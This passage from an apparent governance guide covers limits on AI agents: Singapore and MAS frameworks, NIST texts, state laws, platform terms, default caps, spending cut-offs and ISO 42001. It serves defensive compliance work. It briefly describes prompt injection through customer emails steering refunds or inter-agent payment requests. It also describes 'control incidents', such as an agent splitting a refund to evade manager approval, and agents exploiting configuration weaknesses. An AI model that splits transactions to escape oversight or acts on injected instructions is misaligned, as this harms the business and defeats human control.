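Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) covers attacks on agents in more detail in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), published on 17 June 2026 after a public consultation from October to December 2025. The document is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems and their companion guide. IMDA's framework, last updated on 5 June, still links to the consultation draft, so readers will need to find the June version separately.

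The addendum shows system owners how to map an agent's workflow and find where an attacker could interfere. IMDA recommends the draft for its method of taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. In the refund agent, the customer's email is untrusted. If the model reads the email and then chooses the bank account for the refund, an attacker's text can influence where the money goes. The shop can prevent this by having the payment software send refunds only to the original card.

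The addendum also contains controls for each stage of development, with worked examples that include coding assistants, customer onboarding and fraud detection. CSA says system owners "may consider" the measures in the companion guide, and the addendum supports the same owners. Like the British NCSC's guidance, the addendum is advice and creates no duty of its own, but it may still matter after a data leak.

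### Checking financial agents before they act

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a paper with banks and technology companies, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is operating. MAS thinks agents increasingly act too fast for people to oversee in practice, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

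SAFR therefore places automatic checkpoints between an agent's proposal and its execution. Suppose a bank's treasury agent proposes moving $2 million to another account. The checkpoint compares the transfer with the agent's mandate and the bank's risk limits, and records the proposal before any money moves. If the mandate caps transfers at $1 million, the transfer should not go ahead. Financial institutions set these mandates and limits themselves, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026).

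Xinhua reports that companies have tested the approach in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client services. The approach resembles Terminal 3's payroll controls and has the same weakness, because a checkpoint lets through a foolish transfer if it falls within the mandate.

SAFR can technically enforce a limit without making it legally binding. Another law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. These accounts concern the July text, so a firm should check the details in the current version, 1.1, from October 2026.

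MAS's guidelines on AI risk management will matter more to a bank's supervisors. MAS issued a draft on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft sets out what MAS expects of financial institutions that use AI, and it expressly covers agents (Ang and Samynathan, 2026, in *Fintech 2026*). Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS may consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. A bank should check whether MAS has issued the final text before relying on the draft.

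Customers' own agents raise a separate problem. MAS chief Chia Der Jiun has told consumers not to share their financial logins with agents because safeguards are still too weak, Goh reported on 19 November 2026 in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*. An agent that signs in with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online, and the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. IMDA recommends the opposite, which is to give agents a separate identity and narrow permissions.

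MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks and customers' agents exchange information that both sides trust. Goh reports that banks could use the protocol to check an agent's identity and authority. If it also conveyed customers' spending limits, banks could enforce them.

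## Applying NIST's risk profiles and security controls to an agent

Like Singapore's monetary authority, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is still working on a way to identify agents. Much of NIST's completed work on AI predates today's agents, and much of its work on agents is still a draft or a plan. A US deployer therefore has to adapt general documents to its agent and check the status of each one before citing it.

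NIST's newest documents use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments to make this change, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An "SI agent" in these documents can be an ordinary AI agent, such as one that pays refunds.

### The framework's four functions

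NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size or sector. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), is a list of outcomes for an organisation to achieve, grouped under four functions. Suppose a US online shop wants an agent that can pay refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone:

- Govern covers the whole company. The shop decides who is responsible for the agent, trains its staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
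- Map covers the agent's purpose and setting. The shop works out whom the agent could harm and how much risk it will accept, then decides whether to go ahead.
- Measure covers testing, both before launch and regularly afterwards. The shop might count how often the agent pays the wrong amount.
- Manage covers the response. The shop decides which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and acts when something goes wrong.

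NIST expects most organisations to start with Map once they have set up their governance, and then to keep repeating the process. They can choose which outcomes to apply. NIST writes the outcomes as finished states, such as processes that "are in place", rather than as instructions.

These are the outcomes closest to limits on an agent, with a task that the shop could derive from each:

| Outcome | NIST's wording | A task for the refund agent |
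|---|---|---|
| MAP 3.3 | "Targeted application scope is specified and documented" | List the tools the agent needs and block all others |
| MAP 1.5 | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" | Decide how much the shop can afford to lose in a day, and have the payment software stop there |
| MAP 3.5 | "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Name the managers who approve refunds above $100, and test whether they notice errors |
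| MEASURE 2.6 | "it can fail safely" | Disconnect the order system in a test and confirm that the agent pays nothing |
| MANAGE 2.4 | "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" | Give the supervisor on duty a switch that cuts off the payment tool |
| GOVERN 1.7 | "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" | When the agent retires, cancel its credentials and pass open refunds to employees |

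The tasks are much more specific than the outcomes. No outcome in the table mentions a budget, so the daily cap is only one way to apply MAP 1.5. A shop could also meet MAP 1.5 by documenting that it would accept any loss, because the outcome is only that risk tolerance is determined and documented.

MANAGE 2.4 comes closest to a stopping rule. It calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". The shop can apply this test only if it has written down the agent's intended use, so knowing when to stop the agent depends on how well it did the work under Map.

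GOVERN 1.7 covers permanently retiring AI systems. This is easy to neglect with agents, but a forgotten password or access key may keep working after an agent is retired, and another agent could find and use it.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction does not concern oversight or deactivation, but the numbering of the outcomes could change, so a company that cites an outcome should also cite the framework's version.

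### Writing a profile for one agent

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting. In NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a use-case profile covers one application, such as hiring, and a cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as the use of large language models. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI now and a target profile of how it wants to manage it. It can then compare the two to list the work it needs to do.

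For MANAGE 2.4, the shop's current profile might record that only an engineer can switch off the refund agent, and that reaching one on a weekend takes three hours. If the agent pays 120 refunds an hour, averaging $40, it could pay out $14,400 before anyone stopped it. The target profile might let any supervisor stop it within five minutes, which would reduce that amount to $400. To meet the target, the shop has to build the switch and train its supervisors.

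NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles or set a minimum target. An auditor could check whether the shop had met its five-minute target, but could not use NIST's text to judge whether five minutes was good enough.

NIST also writes profiles itself. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed one for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but it was a concept note that operators could not yet apply as a profile.

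The Generative AI Profile, which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote for NIST in 2024, is finished and covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements, leaks of personal data and prompt injection. It suggests actions against each risk and is more specific than the framework about deactivation. It suggests that organisations set criteria for switching a system off, review them regularly and have a procedure for escalating an incident that meets them. The shop could decide, for example, to switch off the agent if more than 1% of a day's refunds went to customers who were not entitled to them.

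The profile deals mainly with what a model generates, much less with what an agent does through its tools. If the refund agent invents a returns policy, the profile's advice on false statements applies. But if the agent then pays refunds under that policy, the shop also needs to know which payments the agent could make, who gave it that authority and whether the shop can get the money back. The profile offers little help with these questions, so the shop could follow its suggestions and still give the agent a payment tool with no daily cap.

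### The October 2026 practices on agents that exceed their limits

The newer *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), deals directly with agents' actions. It is a finished set of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add that it may also apply to deployers of such agents.

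The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If the refund agent, on its own, split a $300 claim into three $100 refunds to avoid waiting for a manager, that could be a control incident. If a customer's email had tricked the agent into splitting the payment, it would not be a control incident, because the agencies would treat the action as instructed. The shop loses $300 either way, and a cap on refunds per order in the payment software would prevent both.

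Several of the practices match the NCSC's advice, including minimum access, a list of approved network destinations and a quick way to shut the agent down. The agencies add that organisations should tell the agent what its task covers and what restrictions apply, and rehearse their response to an incident.

The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses and configuration errors. This is another reason not to rely on written instructions alone, although the practices do include giving clear instructions. After an incident, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before they let the agent resume, whereas the EU AI Act sets no conditions for restarting a suspended agent. The practices on technical controls do not include a limit on spending or computing.

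### How an overlay would adapt a security control

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems. An organisation normally starts with a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and then adapts it to its own system.

An overlay provides much of that adaptation in advance for one type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. An overlay can add or remove controls, set values the catalogue leaves open and explain how a control applies to the technology.

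Take least privilege, which is control AC-6. It allows users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their assigned tasks, so it already covers an agent. One of its enhancements has organisations review the privileges of certain users at certain intervals, but leaves the users and the intervals open. An overlay for agents could adapt the control like this:

1. Keep the basic rule that the agent gets only the access its task requires.
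2. Explain that each tool counts as access, so that an agent with a refund tool it does not need breaks the rule.
3. Fill in the open values, for example by having someone review every agent's tools every 30 days.
4. Add an enhancement that logs each use of a powerful tool.

An overlay for a system with several agents would have to limit what the agents can request from each other, as well as what each can do itself. Suppose one agent reads customers' emails but cannot make payments, and a second agent makes payments when the first requests them. Each has only the access it needs, yet a malicious email could still cause a payment by getting the first agent to request one.

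These adaptations are only illustrations, because NIST's project page did not list an agent overlay when it was updated on 20 October 2026. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts which customers will leave. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts agents in the last of five planned volumes, which will cover single agents and groups of agents. NIST intended to complete the series in 2027 and to issue the first two drafts by the end of June 2026, but the page did not list either draft in October.

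A deployer can already apply SP 800-53 without an overlay. One of its controls, SC-6, is meant to keep systems available by having an organisation allocate resources by priority or quota. This resembles a budget limit and could justify a cap on the refund agent's computing time, but it does not concern the money the agent pays out.

### Agent identity and the AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, removing obstacles to protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' security and identity. The initiative imposes no duties on deployers.

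Deployers may come across references to a planned "interoperability profile" for agents. NIST's launch page for the initiative mentions voluntary guidelines and interoperable protocols but no such profile. Until NIST publishes a draft, a company has no profile to comply with and has reason to be wary of a supplier that claims to be ready for one.

The work on identity is further along. NIST's draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked companies how they might identify agents in their systems and which standards they could use. Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST has since released a summary of them and set up an online collection of resources, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST is still deciding whether a practical demonstration would be the best next step and has not yet drafted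 a project description.

In the meantime, deployers can follow the advice in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. Like the NCSC and IMDA, NIST wants each agent to have its own identity instead of using an employee's password. It also warns against access keys that work for months and give access to everything a service offers. Anyone who finds such a key, perhaps in a log file, can use it.

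The shop could replace the refund agent's permanent key with a credential that expires after an hour and works only for refunds. This would limit the damage from a theft, but a thief could still pay refunds for up to an hour. The post mentions a technique that ties a credential to its rightful holder, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

NIST shares IMDA's concern that too many approval requests make people careless, and compares the problem to attackers who keep sending login requests to an employee until one is accepted. One remedy is for a person to approve the agent's planned actions in advance. The shop's manager might approve a plan to refund 40 customers whose parcels the courier lost, and the software would then block any refund outside the plan.

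One reader objected in a comment on the post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The refund agent, for example, could use a valid credential to refund the wrong customer, so the shop also needs to check each transaction, such as by comparing the claim with the order.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

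| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Finished in 2023, under revision |
| Generative AI Profile | Finished in 2024 |
| SP 800-53 controls | Finished and in use |
| Key practices on control incidents | Finished in October 2026 |
| Classification of attacks on agents | Draft |
| Agent identity | Draft concept paper, no project description |
| Overlay for agents | Planned |
| Interoperability profile for agents | Not among the plans NIST announced at the launch |

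### How federal rules and contracts make NIST's texts binding

So far, laws and contracts have made NIST's security controls binding much more often than its AI framework.

Federal information security law and FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, require civilian agencies to apply controls from SP 800-53. An agency that runs an agent on a system in the moderate or high category must therefore already apply least privilege, whether or not an overlay exists. An auditor can check this by comparing the agent's permissions with its task. An agency that fails the check is more likely to face a critical audit, or to lose permission to run the system, than to pay a fine.

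The AI framework has less force even inside government. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. These practices include human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. The memorandum does not make NIST's framework compulsory. Agencies should check for later changes, given the new executive order.

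Federal regulators can also write their own guidance for private companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC (2026) bases an agent's risk on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework's considerations are illustrative and set no fixed limits, but a bank should expect an examiner to ask which actions its agent may take. The bank could start its answer with the scope it documented under MAP 3.3.

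Contracts extend NIST's security requirements to private companies. A standard Pentagon clause requires suppliers that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements based on SP 800-53. SP 800-171 includes least privilege, so a supplier may breach its contract if its agent can open every engineering drawing but needs only three. A supplier that lies about its compliance can face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

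Private contracts can refer to the AI framework too, but a promise to "align with the NIST AI RMF" commits a supplier to little, because companies may choose which outcomes to apply. A customer would do better to attach the supplier's target profile to the contract. For example, if the profile requires that a supervisor be able to stop the agent within five minutes, the customer can test it.

### State laws that refer to NIST

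Some states reward companies for following NIST's guidance but don't require it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, probably counts as one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot fix is up to $200,000.

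The Texas defence will rarely matter to the shop, because an agent that pays wrong refunds by mistake does not break this law. The defence also gives the shop no reason to set a daily cap, since the profile does not include one. But the Act refers to the latest version of the profile, so NIST could change what the defence requires by revising it, without a vote in Texas.

An older Ohio law may be more useful. Since 2018, it has given businesses a defence to certain data breach lawsuits if their written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including SP 800-53. If the refund agent leaked customers' addresses, the shop could cite the agent's narrow permissions as evidence that it had followed its programme. The defence covers claims that poor security caused the breach, but not a customer's claim for an unpaid refund.

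Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a broader defence for companies that follow NIST's framework, but lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 and continued to discuss replacing it. A company would therefore need to check the current statute before relying on the defence. A December 2025 federal executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful challenge could block one.

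Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires the deployer of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" NIST's framework or a comparable standard. An electricity company whose agent can disconnect parts of the grid must therefore have such a policy, but the Act lets the company decide whether the policy limits how many customers the agent may cut off at once.

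## Using the terms and built-in limits of agent platforms

Even where the law lets a company choose its agent's limits, the platform that runs the agent may impose some. A business that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Google agrees to terms that forbid some uses and set conditions on others. Agent software also comes with some limits switched on, such as requiring approval before the agent edits a file. Other limits, such as a monthly spending cap, take effect only once the customer sets them.

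Contract terms bind the customer but rarely stop the agent, whereas built-in limits can stop it, though the customer can usually change them.

### Human review under the platforms' terms

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on human review. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy lists 11 high-risk areas, including credit, insurance, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation from the model before the customer acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one for that work.

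Unlike the EU AI Act, Anthropic's policy requires a person to review each loan decision by a bank's lending agent before the bank acts on it. The policy waives this review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loans. If the agent handled 300 applications a day and each review took five minutes, the bank would need 25 hours of credit officers' time every day.

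The bank could avoid most of these reviews by leaving the decision to a conventional scoring program. Anthropic does not require a review if the model only applies a fixed formula and makes no judgement about the person. The agent could then collect the documents, run the program and pay out the loan, although the bank would still have to comply with the law on automated decisions.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". The rule covers decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests. OpenAI does not specify whether someone must review each action beforehand, or how large the effect must be for the rule to apply. Refusing a mortgage clearly counts, but a $40 refund is probably too small.

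Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google Cloud incorporates into its contracts, has a narrower rule. It requires human supervision only for automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains. A bank could argue that its agent needs supervision when it refuses loans but not when it approves them.

Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, last revised in April 2025, requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that may have consequences for someone's finances, job or legal position. If a system acts with little or no human intervention, customers must also give people adequate controls to monitor it, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially if an action is irreversible and may cause harm. This requirement is contractual and applies to a shop's refund agent as well as a bank's lending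 agent, though what counts as "adequate" is open to argument.

This code is separate from Microsoft's advice. In the transparency note for Foundry Agent Service, its platform for building agents, Microsoft advises customers to avoid uses that could affect people's access to credit. A bank that ignores this advice does not breach the code by doing so, as long as its oversight is appropriate.

### Disclosure, forbidden uses and machinery

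Refunds are not on Anthropic's list of high-risk areas, so its policy does not require the shop to have a human review them. But the shop's agent must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. Unlike Article 50 of the EU AI Act, Anthropic's policy makes no exception where this is obvious from the context.

The four companies' main terms compare as follows:

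| Platform | Human review | Disclosure | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person reviews each high-risk recommendation, with some exceptions | Required for agents that talk to the public, and for people affected by high-risk recommendations | A warning, slower service, suspension or termination |
| OpenAI | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | No general rule, but a ban on deceit and impersonation | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal |
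| Microsoft | "Appropriate" oversight of consequential decisions, and controls to intervene | Required for AI-generated output, decisions and actions | Loss of access, at Microsoft's sole discretion |
| Google | Supervision of decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk domains | No general rule, but a ban on certain deceptive claims | Suspension |

Some terms forbid uses that the law allows. The EU AI Act bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and education, whereas Microsoft prohibits customers from inferring anyone's emotions from their speech patterns or facial expressions. A shop that used a Microsoft service to detect angry callers by their voices would breach its contract even where the practice was lawful.

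Google Cloud does not allow customers to use its generative AI services in a website or app that people under 18 are likely to visit, and may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects a violation. A shop that sells video games or school bags should check this clause before it builds a refund agent on Google's models.

Google's terms also make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for the systems it connects to, and for supervising it. Google promises to defend customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over what its models generate, but under the terms, an agent's actions don't count as generated output. In October 2026, Google extended its list of restricted uses to cover agents explicitly, according to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas. The customer's promise to cover Google's losses now also includes breaches involving an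 agent.

Anthropic's strictest conditions concern machinery. If a model controls equipment that could injure someone, and nobody approves each command, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment itself, or a controller "independent of model output", must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature. A warehouse would breach the policy if it limited its robots' speed only by instructing the model to drive them slowly.

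In this case, a contract requires a technically enforced limit. Anthropic has no similar rule for software agents, so the shop may rely on written instructions to limit refunds, though this is unwise. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden actions, including making unauthorised payments and using stored credentials to sign in to another person's account without permission. None of these policies requires a customer to cap what its agent spends.

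Platforms can scan the text that passes through their models for breaches such as fraud or malware, but this text will rarely show whether a credit officer read a recommendation or just clicked "approve". Applicants who suspect that nobody reviewed their case usually cannot enforce the platform's terms, because they are not parties to the contract.

When a platform suspends a customer, the customer's agents also stop, possibly after a payment but before the message that confirms it. Deployers should therefore plan for a sudden suspension as carefully as they plan for using a stop button themselves.

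### Where each limit acts during a run

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI agent to refund a $140 coffee grinder. A developer has already set the first limit by connecting the agent only to the tools for looking up orders, requesting refunds and sending emails.

Platforms make it easy to connect an agent to too much. Foundry Agent Service includes a tool with more than 1,400 ready-made connections to other software, as well as tools that operate a browser or a computer. It also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Some connections have built-in limits. For example, an agent that searches a company's SharePoint files for an employee can open only the files that the employee is allowed to open.

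The agent finds the order and requests a $140 refund. The shop requires approval above $100, so the software holds the request until a manager approves it. Coding agents often have similar approval prompts by default. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code could read a project's files without approval but needed it to edit a file or run most commands. Users could approve a type of command permanently or switch to a mode that skipped the prompts.

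The manager agrees, but the payment service returns an error, and the agent keeps retrying with the same result. A cap on steps or time would end this loop. In 2025, the OpenAI Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, by default ended a run with an error after ten turns. A turn is one call to the model plus any tools the model then uses.

A model can request several tools in one turn, so a step cap of ten turns can still allow more than ten payments. The count also resets with each run, so if the shop's software automatically restarts every failed run, the agent can continue indefinitely in batches of ten turns.

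Each turn also uses tokens, the pieces of text by which platforms measure and charge for a model's work. A cap on tokens can block the next request to the model once the agent has used up its allowance. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) places this cap in a gateway, software between the agent and the model that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud have to set up themselves. It also recommends a cap on steps and retries, and a circuit breaker for each tool, which stops calls to a tool that keeps failing. In the shop, the circuit breaker would probably act first, because the payment errors would trigger it long before the agent had used many tokens.

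If all these limits fail, an administrator can suspend the agent by disabling it on the platform or revoking its credentials. The administrator should revoke the agent's access to payments as well as to the model, in case a refund is already queued.

These are some of the limits that products applied by default in 2025:

| Product | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked before editing files or running most commands, with no cap on turns |
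| OpenAI Agents SDK | Ended a run after 10 turns |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents | Ended a session after 15 minutes without activity, or after 8 hours in total |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents | Disabled a customer's own agents at 125% of its prepaid capacity |

Companies can change these defaults in any update, so a deployer should check the documentation for the version it uses and then test the limit. The defaults also protect against different kinds of failure. An eight-hour session limit is sensible for an agent that analyses a large set of documents, but it would hardly protect the shop from an agent that pays a wrong refund every minute, because the agent could pay 480 of them before the session ended.

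### Spending alerts and cut-offs

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. A financial company had assigned an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. No attacker was involved, but when the agent's tool failed to format a corrupted record, the agent kept trying to fix the problem. It made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

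A spending alert would have notified the company of the problem but would not have stopped the agent. OpenAI also offers a cut-off, which it calls a hard limit. When spending reaches it, the platform rejects the affected requests with an error, as OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains. Customers can set either one for their whole organisation or for a single project.

The labels on these settings don't reliably describe what they do. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap for OpenAI projects because the platform rejected requests above it. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the monthly budget as a "soft" threshold that let requests continue. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. A company that set a budget in 2024 and never checked it could have lost its cut-off without noticing.

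Anthropic lets a customer set a monthly spending cap for the organisation and lower ones for its workspaces, which separate different teams or products. A workspace without its own cap can spend as much as the whole organisation, according to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026). If the shop runs a coding agent and a refund agent under one $5,000 cap, a loop in the coding agent could use up the money and stop refunds for the rest of the month. Putting the agents in separate workspaces, with caps of $4,000 for the coding agent and $1,000 for the refund agent, would prevent this.

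An agent's software also has to handle a spending cut-off correctly. OpenAI returns error 429 both when a customer reaches a spending limit and when a customer sends requests too quickly. Programs often respond to sending requests too quickly by waiting and trying again. But OpenAI warns that retrying will not restore access after a spending cut-off, so the agent's software should read the more specific error code and alert a person. Anthropic returns error 400 for a spending limit and includes in the message when access will resume.

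### Why an agent can overshoot its budget

An agent can exceed a platform's spending limit because the platform needs time to count the tokens, work out the cost and add it to the total, and the agent can send more requests in the meantime. OpenAI says that enforcement is "not instantaneous" and that spending may slightly exceed the limit. The overshoot is roughly the agent's rate of spending multiplied by the delay.

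At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent spent about $833 a minute and would have reached a $1,000 limit in 72 seconds. OpenAI does not say how late its spending data can arrive, but if the delay had been five minutes, for example, the agent would have spent about another $4,200 before the cut-off. If the $1,000 limit had instead triggered an alert that an employee read half an hour later, the agent would have spent about another $25,000.

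Work in progress can add to the overshoot. In OpenAI's ChatGPT workspaces for companies, a task that has already started may finish slightly over a limit. An administrator can set the limit on extra usage to zero once the company has used up its shared credits, but requests in progress may still leave a small negative balance. Letting them finish is reasonable because interrupting them could leave work half done, but a company with hundreds of agents running at once should allow for the extra usage.

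A deployer can reduce the overshoot by setting the limit below the amount it can afford to lose, or by slowing the agent down. If each call cost the same, a maximum of 20 calls a minute would have limited the accounting agent's spending to about $67 a minute, and a five-minute delay would have cost about $330.

None of these caps covers the money an agent pays out through its tools. Suppose the shop caps its refund agent's model use at $500 a month, and an average refund uses five cents' worth of tokens. The agent could process 10,000 refunds before the cut-off and, at up to $100 each, pay out as much as $1 million. The shop needs a separate daily cap in its payment software, which can count each refund before sending the money and so stop without exceeding the cap.

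A cap on one product also does not limit spending on another. OpenAI's monthly budget for a ChatGPT workspace does not cover spending through its API, the interface developers use to connect their software to the model. A company that set a $10,000 cap on each could spend $20,000 in total.

### What developers document about monitoring and stopping

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) covers 30 of the most widely used agents, including chat products, agents that operate a browser and agents for business processes. It records information in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It studies a small number of products in depth because widely used agents are likely to have the greatest effect.

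For 12 of the 30 agents, the index found either no way for users to monitor their usage or only a notice when they reached a rate limit. It found no documented way to stop four agents that could act autonomously. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw an agent from service.

A control may exist even if no public description mentions it, since a developer may explain it only to paying customers. But a company choosing an agent cannot rely on a stop button that nobody has described, so it should ask the supplier for a demonstration before signing the contract. A switch that stops every agent is a poor substitute for one that stops a single agent, because a shop may hesitate to shut down every agent over a few wrong refunds if that would also stop order tracking.

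In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 21% of enterprises could not stop runaway agent spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). The median enterprise used three platforms to coordinate its agents. This may be part of the problem, because an employee who notices a high total bill first has to find out which platform the agent responsible is running on.

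### How much protection a removable limit gives

Customers can raise or remove most of these limits, which may reduce the protection they give. A developer can raise a cap from ten turns to 1,000 by editing one line of code, and someone who is tired of approval prompts can switch them off. OpenAI itself loosens some limits by automatically moving customers to higher usage tiers as they spend more, which usually lets them send requests faster.

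Defaults still matter because many failures come from problems nobody considered. A default limit of ten turns stops a looping agent even if the developer never thought about loops, but a spending cap doesn't help that developer if someone has to find it and switch it on. In Churchill's account, nobody had set a stopping point for the accounting agent, and even a crude cap on attempts would have made the bill much smaller.

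The survey result weakly supports this argument: 21% of enterprises could not stop an agent's spending in real time, although major platforms offer hard limits. Some of these enterprises may have set limits that acted too slowly or covered only one of their platforms, and the figure does not show how many customers keep the defaults.

Defaults probably protect customers least when an agent does long and complicated work. An agent that rewrites a large program may need hundreds of turns, so its developer will soon hit a ten-turn cap and might remove it instead of working out a suitable number. Approval prompts have a similar weakness, because users have the most reason to switch them off when they appear most often.

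Removing a limit may also breach the platform's terms. Anthropic prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing the restrictions in its products, although changing a setting that the product offers is probably not a bypass. Microsoft requires "strong technical controls" on the actions of its customers' applications to reduce misuse, and a customer that switched off every limit and replaced none of them would struggle to show that it had complied. For high-risk agents in the EU, the provider's instructions for use may also make a limit binding.

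Default limits are therefore worth keeping to guard against oversights, but they cannot protect a company from an employee who can turn them off. The company can prevent this by restricting who may change them. In 2025, for example, Claude Code let administrators set all their employees' computers to block the mode that skips approval prompts. The shop could store its refund cap in the payment system, where the agent's developer cannot edit it, and let only the finance manager raise it.

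## Choosing technical standards and certificates for agents

Customers and insurers cannot see from outside whether a company stores its refund cap where the agent's developer cannot change it. Standards and certificates can give them some evidence. A company can earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. Developers use the OWASP list of security risks and the Model Context Protocol when they build agents, but neither leads to a certificate.

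### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and continually improving" an AI management system, according to ISO. Such a system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so an online shop could get a certificate even if it bought its refund agent from another company. The certification company DQS says the 2023 edition is current.

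Control A.9.4, in the standard's Annex A, comes closest to a scope limit. It requires an organisation to use an AI system according to its intended uses and documentation, much as Article 26 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. However, an organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission. Annex A has no equivalent control for spending or for a stop button. As under NIST's framework, a shop could cap its daily refunds or record that it accepts the risk.

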